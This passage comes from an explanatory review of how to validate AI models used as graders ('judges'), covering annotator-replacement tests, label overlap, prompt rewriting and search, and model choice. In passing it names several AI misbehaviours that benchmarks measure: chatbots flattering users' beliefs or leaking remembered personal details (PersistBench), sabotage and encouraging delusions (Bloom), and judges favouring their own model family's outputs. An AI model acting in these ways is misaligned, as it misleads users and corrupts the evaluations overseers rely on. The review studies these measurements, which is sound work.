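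The same bias can make a jury look worse than it is. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) chose the most accurate single judge and scored it on the same items, which favours that judge over a jury that wasn't selected that way. On ordered grades, the median of three models beat that judge on only one dataset, by 1.4 points, with an interval from 2.8 points behind to 5.1 points ahead. That interval is too wide to show which was better.

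### The Alternative Annotator Test

A team may need only a judge good enough to replace a human annotator, rather than the best one. Calderon and colleagues built the Alternative Annotator Test to decide whether a judge meets that standard. The test requires at least three human annotators and, they estimate, 50 to 100 outputs.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chen each pass or fail the same 100 replies from the store's chatbot. The test first leaves out Ana and asks, for each reply, whether the judge or Ana is closer to Ben and Chen. If Ben and Chen disagree with each other, the judge and Ana each match one of them, so the result is a tie. It is also a tie if the judge and Ana give the same verdict. Only the remaining replies produce a winner. (For numerical grades, the test compares distances from the other annotators' grades instead.)

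Suppose that out of 100 replies, the judge is closer on 14, Ana is closer on 16, and they tie on 70. Ties count for both sides, so the judge is at least as close as Ana on 84% of replies, and Ana is at least as close as the judge on 86%.

The judge is slightly behind Ana but much cheaper, so the test subtracts an allowance, ε, from the human's figure. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers, since experts cost the most. A t-test then checks whether the judge's 0.84 is significantly above Ana's reduced figure. The judge wins with an allowance of 0.2, which reduces Ana's figure to 0.66 (p is about 0.0007), but not with an allowance of 0.1, which reduces it to 0.76 (p is about 0.07).

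The test repeats these steps with Ben left out and then with Chen left out. Three comparisons give the judge three chances to win by luck, so a standard correction, the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, makes the threshold stricter to limit the expected share of false wins among declared wins to 5%. The winning rate is the share of annotators the judge beats after this correction. The judge passes if the rate is at least 0.5, which here means beating at least two of the three annotators.

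A pass therefore means that the judge is not much worse than a typical annotator, given what it saves. The result depends heavily on the allowance. In the example, the same verdicts on the same replies count as a win over Ana if she is an expert but not if she is a crowdworker. Larger allowances for experts make sense given what experts cost, but they make the test most lenient for specialist work, where a wrong verdict may do the most harm. A team grading medical advice should probably choose a smaller allowance.

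Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets, including restaurant reviews, climate articles, summaries, images of skin lesions and emotional support for queer teenagers. They tested six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Llama model and a small Mistral model. All six are now well out of date, so the results are better evidence about the test than about current judges. With a plain prompt, at least one model passed on eight of the ten datasets.

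On five datasets, they also tried adding four worked examples to the prompt, asking for step-by-step reasoning, and taking a majority vote across models and prompts. The examples helped nearly every judge, and two judges now passed the test on the summaries. Step-by-step reasoning made results worse in 45% of cases, and voting did no better than adding examples to a single judge's prompt.

That left MT-Bench as the only dataset on which no model passed. Its chatbot comparisons were the basis for the 2023 claim that judges agree with people as often as people agree with each other. The result doesn't quite refute that claim, because the sample had only 120 comparisons with about two annotators each, so leaving one annotator out often left a single person to compare with.

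A model could also pass the test on a whole dataset but fail on parts of it. For the skin lesions, the models passed the test on questions about colour but struggled with shape, such as whether the border was irregular. A team with several criteria should run the test on each one, so it needs enough labels for each.

The number of outputs needed depends mainly on the allowance, ε. With ε at 0.2, the best model began to pass before 100 outputs on most datasets, and before 50 on half of them. With ε at 0.1, it usually needed 100 to 150. On three datasets, it failed at 0.1 regardless of the number of outputs.

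A low winning rate can mean too few labels as well as a bad judge, because small samples make wins harder to prove. On a dataset of word associations, GPT-4o beat half of the annotators when the test used all the data, but an average of 17% with random draws of three annotators and 100 outputs. To compare judges, Calderon and colleagues instead recommend the average of the judge's "at least as close" figures, 0.84 in Ana's case, which doesn't systematically fall as the sample shrinks. This average looks flattering because every tie counts in the judge's favour, so it is better for ranking judges than for deciding whether one is good enough.

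The newer AltRA-Test, which doesn't require the same people to label everything, needs a similar number of labelled outputs. Omar and colleagues found that judges that passed with 300 outputs often passed with about 100 too. Each output still needs at least three human labels. By default, swapping in the judge may increase the existing disagreement among people by at most a tenth. If people's chance-corrected agreement is 0.70, it may fall to 0.67, and if it is 0.40, to 0.34. They advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because there is then little agreement for the judge to preserve.

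### When annotators share few outputs

Teams often divide outputs among annotators to save time, so few outputs are labelled by more than one person. Without this overlap, the team can't measure how often annotators agree with each other, which leaves it with no human baseline for the judge.

If two annotators split 1,000 outputs with a 5% overlap, they both label 50 of them. If they agree on 40 of those and each passes about half, their kappa is 0.60, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.8. A judge with a kappa of 0.60 against one annotator could therefore agree with that annotator much more or much less than the other annotator does. A 25% overlap gives them 250 shared outputs and narrows the interval to about 0.5 to 0.7, but requires 1,250 labels instead of 1,050.

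SnipVote's *LLM Judge Validation Under Sparse Overlap* (2026) is a brief AI-written summary of a September 2026 paper of the same name. It reports that at 5% overlap, teams would make the wrong decision about deploying a judge 25% of the time and fail to pick the best of ten judges 65% of the time. Picking at random would fail 90% of the time, so the labels help, but not nearly enough. The recommended overlap is about 25% for judges clearly above or below the required standard, and borderline judges presumably need more.

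The choice of outputs that annotators share also matters. SnipVote reports that spreading the overlap across informative groups of outputs, instead of drawing it at random, can halve the number of good judges rejected by mistake. For the store's chatbot, the shared replies could include some about refunds, some about deliveries and some about returns. *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling* (Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same kind of sampling for judges of search results. The team should still draw outputs at random within each group, and weight each group by its actual proportion of all outputs when calculating overall agreement.

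A team whose labels all come from one principal expert can compare judges with that expert without any overlap.

### When more labels don't help

Labelling several attempts at the same task adds less information than labelling attempts at different tasks. Suppose 100 labelled outputs are five attempts at each of 20 tasks. A judge that misunderstands a task may get all five attempts wrong. If its errors on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the 100 outputs carry about as much information as 33 unrelated ones. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) found this problem in a method for deciding how many of a judge's verdicts a team could accept without human review. The method treated every attempt as independent and was supposed to exceed its error limit at most 5% of the time. In tests that resampled whole tasks, it exceeded the limit 17.5% of the time. An expert's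 time would be better spent labelling one attempt at each of 100 tasks.

A larger sample also won't fix a badly designed question. Suppose a reply gives the return period as "about a month", and either a pass or a fail would be reasonable. If the form forces annotators to choose, most may pass it out of habit, and a judge that fails it is marked wrong for a reasonable verdict. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) found that standard checks against such labels can select a judge that performs up to 34% worse than one chosen by other methods. In one case, forced choices ranked the best judge second from last. More labels of the same kind would only have made the team more confident in the wrong answer. Letting annotators mark both verdicts as acceptable would work better.

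### Choosing a judge with 50 labels

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a fairly typical example of how researchers choose a judge in practice. It tests whether chatbots that remember their users misuse those memories, for instance by bringing a personal detail into an unrelated conversation or by flattering a user's known beliefs. A judge grades each response from 1 to 5, and a 3 or higher counts as a failure. To choose judges, the team compared several candidates on sets of 40 to 50 human-labelled samples, using QWK and a human baseline.

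A set of 50 samples is enough to weed out a bad judge. QWK behaves roughly like a correlation when the judge and the people use the scale in a similar way, so a measured QWK of 0.80 on 50 samples has an interval of about 0.67 to 0.88. A judge that scores 0.30 has an interval of about 0.02 to 0.53, so the team can safely drop it. But 50 samples are too few to distinguish a judge at 0.80 from one at 0.75, or to show that either is better than a human annotator whose own score is just as uncertain.

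The sample may also provide little evidence of how well the judge separates failures from successes, which the benchmark depends on. QWK penalises a judge equally for giving a 2 where a person gave a 3 and for giving a 1 where a person gave a 2, but only the first error changes the result, from failure to success. In the flattery tests, the median chatbot failed on 97% of samples. If single responses fail nearly as often, a random 50 would include only one or two acceptable ones, too few to test whether the judge recognises them. The team would have to seek out more.

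How much the choice of judge matters depends on the claim. The median failure rate was 53% for memories that leaked into unrelated conversations, and a somewhat inaccurate judge would still show that leaks are common. Ranking 18 chatbots that may differ by only a few points requires a much more accurate judge. Pulipaka and colleagues also checked their results with different judges, which requires no new human labels. If the ranking barely changes from judge to judge, picking the best one matters less, unless they all make the same mistakes.

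## Does rewriting the judge's instructions help? RAND's comparison of five methods

Human labels can also show whether a change to a judge's instructions improves its verdicts. Revising a prompt by hand takes expert time, so researchers have tried having a model rewrite the rubric, splitting the rubric into parts, or using a program to search for a better prompt. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the policy research organisation RAND, compared these approaches with pasting an existing rubric into a prompt and found that the simple prompt usually worked better.

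### The five methods

The single-rubric method calls the judge once per output. The prompt contains the grading instruction, a description of each grade, the question and the response. RAND took the wording from the benchmarks' rubrics and didn't tune it.

Metaprompting has a model rewrite that rubric first. The model gets the rubric, some sample questions, and instructions to add an expert persona, decision rules, worked examples, edge cases and a fixed output format, but it gets no human grades. For school essays, it produced a prompt with the persona "Dr. Elena Vargas", who rates five aspects of an essay from 1 to 6 and combines the ratings by rule. The rules contradict each other. A well-argued essay with the lowest rating for both vocabulary and grammar meets the conditions for a score of 2 and for a score of 1.

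The list-of-items method suits checklist rubrics. The judge scores one item per call as 0 or 1, and the output's score is the sum of item scores.

Criteria decomposition is for more subjective rubrics. The model o4-mini splits the rubric into a few criteria, each with subcriteria that have their own grading scales. The judge grades each subcriterion, and the final grade is a weighted combination. A numerical search finds the weights that give the lowest error on 85 graded examples. In one version for the essays, structure and coherence got 49% of the weight, while language and grammar got 8%.

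Automatic prompt search uses DSPy, an open-source framework for tuning prompts. Its MIPROv2 optimiser tries combinations of instructions and worked examples and keeps the one with the lowest error on a set of graded examples.

Criteria decomposition and prompt search both need graded examples, which RAND generated to conserve its scarce expert labels. GPT-4.1 wrote each response to earn a particular grade, and o4-mini graded it. The pipeline kept a response only if o4-mini's grade matched the target and the text wasn't too similar to an existing response. An expert then scanned the set and corrected any wrong grades.

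### The benchmarks and the error measure

RAND tested the methods on four benchmarks with expert grades:

- PERSUADE: 235 argumentative essays by school students, graded from 1 to 6 by two or three experts each.
- HarmBench: 596 responses by language models to harmful requests. Three people each marked whether the model had complied, which gives a score from 0 to 3.
- BioTAQ: 48 long answers to specialised biology questions, graded by three biologists with checklists of 1 to 22 items.
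- TwistDNA: 70 logs of AI agents trying to order DNA from a supplier, each graded from 0 to 6 by a biologist.

The five judges were Claude 3.5 Haiku and four OpenAI models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. All are now old, and none is a reasoning model. RAND measured the average distance between the judge's grade and the experts', adjusted for the size of the scale, so on TwistDNA an average miss of 0.6 points is an error of 10%.

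The table shows the error in per cent, so lower is better. "Split" means criteria decomposition for PERSUADE and HarmBench, and the list of items for BioTAQ and TwistDNA.

| Benchmark | Judge | Single rubric | Rewritten | Split | Searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | GPT-4.1 | 13.4 | 13.1 | 13.6 | 20.2 |
| | GPT-4.1 mini | 12.8 | 12.8 | 14.2 | 31.9 |
| | GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.5 | 15.5 | 33.3 |
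| | GPT-4o mini | 12.9 | 15.2 | 16.7 | 30.0 |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.6 | 13.7 | 18.0 | 13.7 |
| HarmBench | GPT-4.1 | 9.8 | 43.6 | 23.5 | 46.9 |
| | GPT-4.1 mini | 11.4 | 43.6 | 21.8 | 11.6 |
| | GPT-4o | 10.5 | 52.4 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| | GPT-4o mini | 14.6 | 43.7 | 25.1 | 14.9 |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.3 | 43.7 | 38.7 | 15.3 |
| BioTAQ | GPT-4.1 | 12.0 | 12.9 | 14.4 | 12.2 |
| | GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2 | 19.2 | 13.6 | 21.3 |
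| | GPT-4o | 13.1 | 14.9 | 14.6 | 28.3 |
| | GPT-4o mini | 17.5 | 18.4 | 14.8 | 20.4 |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3 | 25.8 | 15.5 | 25.1 |
| TwistDNA | GPT-4.1 | 3.8 | 13.3 | 8.6 | 18.8 |
| | GPT-4.1 mini | 4.1 | 4.5 | 8.6 | 18.8 |
| | GPT-4o | 4.5 | 14.1 | 7.6 | 18.8 |
| | GPT-4o mini | 10.5 | 21.4 | 13.1 | 19.8 |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 6.0 | 5.2 | 8.1 | 18.8 |

### What the single rubric gained

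RAND's main result is that the single rubric cut the error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline judges. The 9-point cut was on TwistDNA, where GPT-4.1 had an error of 3.8% and the baseline, the smaller GPT-4.1 nano, had 12.9%. On HarmBench, the cut was 21 to 25 points, depending on the judge, and the baseline was Prometheus, an open model fine-tuned for grading.

But the baseline judges also used the single rubric, so the advantage of 9 to 25 points comes from using a stronger model, not from a simpler prompt.

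The evidence about prompts comes from comparing methods on the same judge. The single rubric had the lowest error in 14 of the table's 20 rows and tied for lowest in one more. Many of the differences are small, and RAND's significance tests compared each method with the baseline judges, not with the single rubric. On BioTAQ, with only 48 answers, GPT-4.1's error of 12.0% had a 95% interval of 8.6% to 16.3%.

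Some failures are far too large to be due to chance. On HarmBench, the rewritten rubric made all five judges worse than Prometheus, whose error was 34.6%. Where rewriting beat the single rubric, the gain was less than a point. Prompt search did worse than the single rubric in 19 of 20 rows, although on HarmBench the difference was under four points for every judge except GPT-4.1.

The list of items is the only alternative that might be useful. On BioTAQ, it lowered the error of the three weaker judges, especially Claude 3.5 Haiku, but raised the error of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models struggle to check many criteria in one prompt. On TwistDNA, the list made every judge worse, so a team would need to test it on its own task.

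### The comparison with non-experts

RAND also compared GPT-4.1, using the single rubric, with non-experts. Three administrative assistants graded 47 essays each, and three research assistants with at most introductory college biology graded all 48 BioTAQ answers.

On the essays, GPT-4.1's error was 3 points below the non-experts' 16%, a statistically significant difference. On BioTAQ, its error was 1.5 points below their 14%, which was not significant. These figures adjust for differences between individual graders. Without that adjustment, the BioTAQ gap was 5.3 points and significant, so the BioTAQ result depends on how the analysis treats three individual graders. Dev and colleagues call this a small, preliminary pilot, and it can't show how non-experts in general would do.

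The difference in cost is much clearer. Each essay grader took about five hours and cost $300, while GPT-4.1 graded the same number of essays in ten seconds for about 19 cents. These figures leave out the expert grades, which RAND needed to measure the error of both the graders and the model.

### Why automatic search failed

Dev and colleagues think the search overfitted to the synthetic examples, which is plausible given how they made them. They discarded every response that GPT-4.1 and o4-mini graded differently, which probably removed many of the hard borderline cases. For TwistDNA, they rejected a text only if its similarity to another exceeded 0.9999, where 1 is the maximum, so many of the synthetic logs may have been near copies. On the real logs, four of the five judges had exactly the same error, 18.8%. The searched prompts had probably led them to give the same grades as one another,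 perhaps a single grade for every log.

RAND's results for criteria decomposition allow a rough check, because that method also used synthetic examples. With two criteria of three subcriteria each, GPT-4.1 mini had an error of 8% to 9% on synthetic essays and 14.2% on real ones. The synthetic figure comes from cross-validation, which scores each essay with weights fitted on other essays, so the gap more likely comes from differences between synthetic and real essays than from overfitting to particular examples.

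The searched prompt for the essays also wrongly tells the judge to grade from 1 to 4. The experts graded from 1 to 6, so a judge that follows the prompt can never give a 5 or a 6. One of the prompt's worked examples gives a 4 to an error-filled letter that begins "Dear, Principle". A 4 means adequate on the original scale but excellent in this prompt.

Searches on real labels can go wrong in the same way. Wang and Meyerzon (2026), in *How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy*, describe tuning a Dropbox judge that grades search results from 1 to 5. Some candidate prompts changed the scale to 1–3 or 1–4, and others copied usernames and phrases from the training examples. Wang and Meyerzon fixed both problems by forbidding them. Such errors are a good reason to read the winning prompt before trusting its score.

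### Tuning on real human labels

RAND didn't try tuning on real human labels, so its results are little evidence of how well that works. Harada, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) tried it in *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise*, using 200 essays that people had scored. In each of ten rounds, a model graded ten essays from a training set of 100, compared its grades and reasons with the human scores, and rewrote the rubric. The new rubric replaced the old one only if it raised QWK on the other 100 essays.

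Harada and colleagues then tested the final rubrics on held-out essays, 179 from ASAP and 1,100 by English learners from TOEFL11. Four of five models improved on ASAP, one of them by 0.47, but only two of five improved on TOEFL11. Rewriting the official ASAP rubric raised QWK from 0.26 to 0.46, and rewriting a one-sentence rubric, which only asked for a rating from 1 to 6 based on content, raised it from 0.17 to 0.48. On TOEFL11, QWK fell from 0.58 to 0.56 with the official rubric and rose from 0.57 to 0.64 with the one-sentence rubric.

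This looks much like RAND's metaprompting, but here the model could see where its grades differed from people's. It also agreed very poorly with people on ASAP at the start, so it had a lot of room to improve. A team whose judge already agrees well with its expert should expect a smaller improvement.

Even with real labels, the benefit can disappear when the outputs change. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) tuned judges on streams of 500 human-graded turns from online-shop conversations. They retuned each judge up to six times per stream, using only earlier turns, so they always tested it on new ones. Partway through some streams, they abruptly changed the mix of high and low grades.

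In the streams that began with low grades, one method rewrote only the rubric for GPT-5.4 nano. Its median error was 58% below the untuned prompt's before the streams changed, 12% above it right after, and 25% below it after further tuning. Another method, which adds rules and examples, held up better with the open model Gemma 4. Its error was still 31% below the untuned prompt's right after the change, and 51% below by the end. RAND's searched prompts faced a similar jump, from synthetic responses to real ones, without retuning afterwards. Kleinkop and colleagues, though, had a human grade for every turn as soon as the judge had graded it, which few teams could afford.

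Searches can also overfit to a small development set. In *SPEAR*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a search agent that writes its own code to analyse a judge's mistakes, and tested it on judges at LinkedIn. One judge checks whether a hiring assistant has correctly extracted the type of employment from a recruiter's brief. The agent's prompt for this judge had a kappa of 0.82 on 65 development outputs but 0.38 on 65 held-out ones. A prompt from GEPA, the search method that Dropbox used, had a kappa of 0.48 on the development outputs and 0.69 on the held-out ones.

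Lu and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the small samples, and GEPA's score moved in the opposite direction, which supports this. But a team that looked only at the development scores would have chosen the prompt that did worse on the held-out outputs. Tuning can still be worthwhile even when the score drops like this. For a judge of job locations, the kappa of the agent's prompt fell from 0.85 to 0.59, but the starting prompt's kappa was only 0.04 on the full set of 130.

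The result also depends on which measure the search maximises. On the job-location judge, a method called TextGrad ended with a kappa of −0.06, lower than the starting prompt's. TextGrad was maximising raw agreement, and 78% of the labels were the same verdict, so it pushed the judge towards giving that verdict every time. Kappa and balanced accuracy are better measures to maximise when one verdict is much more common than the other.

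Other reports of success are harder to interpret. At Dropbox, searching for a better prompt cut the squared error of a cheaper judge, gpt-oss-120b, from 8.83 to 4.86 on a scale of 0 to 100. The original prompt had been tuned for o3 and had not transferred well. Wang and Meyerzon don't say whether they measured this improvement on held-out labels. With a much smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, the error fell from 46.88 to 17.26, but much of that gain probably came from formatting, because unreadable responses, which counted as completely wrong, dropped from 358 to 9 out of 856. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports that average agreement rose from 0.80 to 0.86 after tuning on 20 labelled samples, but the test set had only ten samples.

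Dropbox used a more cautious method for its o3 judge, which many systems already relied on. People explained the judge's worst errors, and the team turned each explanation into a one-line rule, such as marking down documents more than a year old unless they are evergreen. The search could only choose which of these rules to add, which makes it easier to trace a new error to a particular rule. This seems a sensible choice for a judge that already works well.

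### Which judges benefit from examples

Adding worked examples to a prompt is simpler than rewriting it, but examples don't help every judge either. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Es (2025) tested nine models as judges of whether about 200 responses covered the points in an expert's notes. Es tried a plain prompt, three ways of choosing examples, and automatic optimisation by a coding agent. The table shows F1 scores in per cent, where higher is better. It omits two of the ways of choosing examples, random selection and picking the ones closest to the current task.

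| Judge | Plain prompt | Fixed examples | Automatic optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 86.0 | 94.3 | 95.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.4 | 92.1 | 93.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.0 | 67.8 | 74.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.2 | 92.4 | 95.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.9 | 87.8 | 98.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 89.5 | 80.8 | 56.6 |
| o3-mini | 87.4 | 95.8 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4o | 80.6 | 82.4 | 92.9 |
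| GPT-4o mini | 84.5 | 79.8 | 51.4 |

Es concludes that larger reasoning models gained up to 10 points, while smaller models sometimes got worse. The gains of nearly 10 points include results from automatic optimisation. The largest gain from examples alone was 9.2 points, for Claude Opus 4 with the closest examples. Model size doesn't fully explain the results, since Claude 3.5 Haiku improved with optimisation while GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite got much worse.

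With 200 responses, differences of two or three points could easily be luck, but drops of 33 points are too large to explain that way. Es works on Ragas, a tool for evaluating AI systems, and so has an interest in people using judges, but the article also shows optimisation ruining two of the nine judges, which does little to promote their use. The article doesn't say whether the scored responses were separate from those used for tuning, so the reported gains may be too high.

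The two judges that collapsed had scored about as well as the larger models with the plain prompt, so a team moving to a cheaper model should test it with both the plain rubric and the tuned prompt.

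## Is the most capable model the judge closest to people?

Larger models tend to match human labels better than small ones, so it makes sense to start with the most capable model. But most of the evidence is against the stronger claim that it is the best judge for a particular task. In the 2024 trivia test of three small judges, for example, two had a higher kappa with people than GPT-4 did.

### Bloom's eleven judges

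A direct test comes from Bloom, a tool Anthropic released in December 2025 for measuring unwanted behaviour in AI models. Given a description of a behaviour, such as sabotage or encouraging a user's delusions, Bloom invents situations that might provoke it and runs a model through them. A judge then scores each transcript for how strongly the behaviour appears.

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, explain how they tested candidates for the judge. After they had settled the judge's prompt, they scored 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours and the whole range of scores. Eleven models then scored the same transcripts. These are six of the Spearman correlations with the human scores:

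| Judge | Released | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0.47 |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 0.27 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | August 2025 | 0.23 |

The other five judges were Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. None did better than Sonnet 4.5.

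This order differs from the order of general capability. Sonnet 4.5 beat Opus 4.1 on most benchmarks Anthropic published at its launch, yet it came second here. Sonnet 3.7 is the oldest model in the table and was well behind GPT-5 on most capability tests, but its scores were closer than GPT-5's to the human scores. With only 40 transcripts, a correlation of 0.86 has a 95% interval of about 0.73 to 0.93, and one of 0.47 has an interval of about 0.17 to 0.69. Opus 4.1's lead over GPT-5 is therefore probably real, but Sonnet 3.7's is less certain.

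The prompt may explain part of the gap. Gupta and colleagues had revised it repeatedly to fix mistakes they saw in transcripts, and they say Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 probably did best partly because the mistakes came from those two models. GPT-5 might have done better with a prompt revised to fix its own mistakes.

GPT-5 was also less consistent. When each judge scored 50 transcripts five times, the Claude models almost never changed a score, while GPT-5's scores varied a lot for some behaviours. Random variation lowers a correlation, so averaging several GPT-5 scores per transcript would probably have reduced the difference. The test is good evidence that Opus 4.1 was the right judge for Bloom's prompt at the time, but weaker evidence that Claude models are better judges in general.

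### Ten models, three prompts and four scales

Bloom's test varied only the model. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) also varied the prompt and the grading scale. It used ten models, eight of them newer than any in Bloom's test. The judges rated about 500 sentences for sentiment, from very negative to very positive, and about 500 others for toxicity. Ten people had rated each sentiment sentence and 15 had rated each toxicity sentence, all on a scale from 1 to 7.

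Each model used three prompts: a bare instruction, a short prompt with three examples, and a long one with detailed rules and more examples. It rated on four scales: 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100. Each combination of model, prompt and scale is one judge design, which makes 120 designs for each kind of rating.

Most designs came close to the human average. After conversion to the seven-point scale, a design's bias (its average rating minus the average human rating) was typically only 0.11 points in either direction. The table shows how far the bias moved, on average, when Vaugrante and Hagendorff changed one choice and kept the others fixed:

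| Choice changed | Sentiment | Toxicity | Toxicity without the −3 to 3 scale | Largest single shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Prompt | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| Model | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.53 |

Vaugrante and Hagendorff call the model the dominant source of variance, but averaged over both kinds of rating, changing the scale moved the bias slightly more than changing the model did (0.13 points against 0.11). Most of the scale's effect comes from the −3 to 3 scale. Judges using it rated toxicity too high, probably because the zero in the middle suggests "neutral" when it is supposed to mean "moderately toxic". Without that scale, the model matters most. The model also largely determines whether a judge rates too high or too low. Changing it reversed the direction of the bias in 83% of comparisons, against 53% or fewer for the scale or the prompt.

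No model was consistently the best judge. Vaugrante and Hagendorff ranked the ten models by chance-corrected agreement with people under each of the 12 combinations of prompt and scale. Five models ranked first at least once on sentiment, and six on toxicity. GLM-5.3 ranked first on toxicity under four combinations and ninth under two others. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, ranked in the top three for sentiment on the seven-point scales but eighth or lower on the 0 to 100 scale.

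The ranks change so easily because the judges are nearly tied. On toxicity, the average distance between a judge's rating and the human one ranged from 0.56 points for Haiku 4.5 to 0.71 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Claude Sonnet 5, a newer and larger model from the same company as Haiku, was at 0.62. For ratings like these, a team could reasonably pick the cheapest of the ten. If it wants to compare judges, it should use the prompt and scale it intends to keep, since a different model may win under another combination.

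### Checking answers against a key

In the same study, the ten models checked 600 answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-level questions. Each judge saw the correct answer and decided whether Gemini's matched it. Vaugrante and Hagendorff again used three prompts and ran each model at its default reasoning effort and at a lower one.

The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, and 96.4% at the lower effort. GPT-OSS-120B, which had the lowest correlation with people in Bloom's test, was the most accurate at 97.9%. GPT-5.5 was right 97.0% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 96.3%, the same as Haiku 4.5. Matching an answer to a key and recognising sabotage in a long transcript are evidently different skills, and a single capability ranking can't predict how well a model will do at both.

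The study counted the majority verdict as correct wherever at least 90% of the 60 designs agreed, so a judge that alone noticed an error would have been marked wrong. People decided the correct verdict for only the remaining 47 answers. On those, GPT-OSS-120B was right 81% of the time, compared with 64% for GPT-5.5 and 60% for Sonnet 5, so its lead doesn't come only from siding with the majority.

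Judges with similar accuracy made different kinds of mistake. Gemini 3.7 Flash made about 36 errors per 600 answers, and about 35 of them were wrong answers that it passed. GPT-5.6 Terra made about 26 errors, of which only 11 were wrong answers that it passed. Another Gemini model wrote the answers, so Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that Gemini 3.7 Flash's leniency may be related to self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs or those of its model family. They didn't test this with answers from other developers' models.

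Longer prompts made the judges stricter. Wrong answers that the judge passed made up 81% of all errors with the bare instruction and 52% with the longest prompt. Total errors rose from 406 to 475 over 12,000 verdicts. A team that mainly wants to avoid passing bad answers might accept the extra errors, but it would see the benefit only if it measured the true positive rate and true negative rate separately.

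### Three judges against an average one

Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend combining two or three models. In their test on the sentence ratings, they averaged the three ratings in every possible group of three designs that used different models. The groups' bias was 37% lower than an average single judge's on sentiment and 35% lower on toxicity. When all three members used the same prompt and scale, it was 28% and 19% lower. Adding a second judge helped most, and going beyond three helped little.

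In points, these reductions are small: from about 0.07 to 0.04 on sentiment and from 0.16 to 0.10 on toxicity. Simply avoiding the −3 to 3 scale brought the average single judge's toxicity bias down to 0.11, which is almost as good and costs nothing. Without that scale, Sonnet 5 alone averaged 0.06. (The groups could include designs that used the bad scale, so the comparison is a little hard on them.)

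Averaging the models' ratings is also almost certain to improve the result this test measures. If one model rates toxicity too high and another too low, their biases partly cancel. That helps a team that wants the average toxicity of a large set of sentences, but it is much weaker evidence that the group agrees better with people on any one sentence. The test compares the group with an average judge, so it can't show whether a group beats the best single judge.

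### What a larger judge gains

Models from different developers differ in training as well as size. In *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025) isolated size more cleanly by giving the same prompt to six models from the Qwen2.5 family. "B" stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. Human agreement is the share of 6,500 comparisons between two chatbot answers in which the judge and a person gave the same verdict. Rank correlation measures how closely the judge's ranking of 26 chatbots matched people's ranking.

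| Judge size | Human agreement | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| 1.5B | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| 3B | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| 7B | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| 32B | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| 72B | 0.50 | 0.88 |

This is the clearest support for the claim that capable models judge better on average. Agreement with people rises at every step. The smallest judges do no better than guessing, which would match a person's verdict about a third of the time, since the person could prefer either answer or call a tie. Judges below 7B did no better than a rule that always prefers the longer answer.

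But the gains shrink as the judge grows. Making the judge ten times larger, from 7B to 72B, added five points of agreement. The 32B and 72B judges were effectively tied at ranking chatbots, because their correlations varied by 0.05 to 0.07 between random samples of this size. A team that only needs a ranking could use the 32B judge.

Salinas and colleagues concluded that scaling alone wasn't enough and searched for better designs. They combined seven open models, 80 prompts, and four temperatures (settings for how random the output is), and showed each pair of answers in either one order or both, for a total of 4,480 designs. To save money, they tried all of them on 400 comparisons, kept the best 1,200 for a larger test, and then kept the best 400 for a third test. They estimate that this cost about $2,000, compared with $2 million for running each design through a standard chatbot benchmark.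 On separate test datasets, the designs they selected beat earlier judges, some of which used large commercial models. These models are old, but the result fits newer evidence that a well-designed judge can make up for some difference in capability.

### The comparison answer

Many benchmarks rank models by having a judge compare each model's answers with those of one fixed model, often called the anchor. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested whether the choice of anchor matters as much as the choice of judge. Five judges compared the answers of 22 models to 750 prompts, with each of the 22 serving as the anchor in turn. Don-Yehiya and colleagues then compared the resulting rankings with the human ranking on Chatbot Arena.

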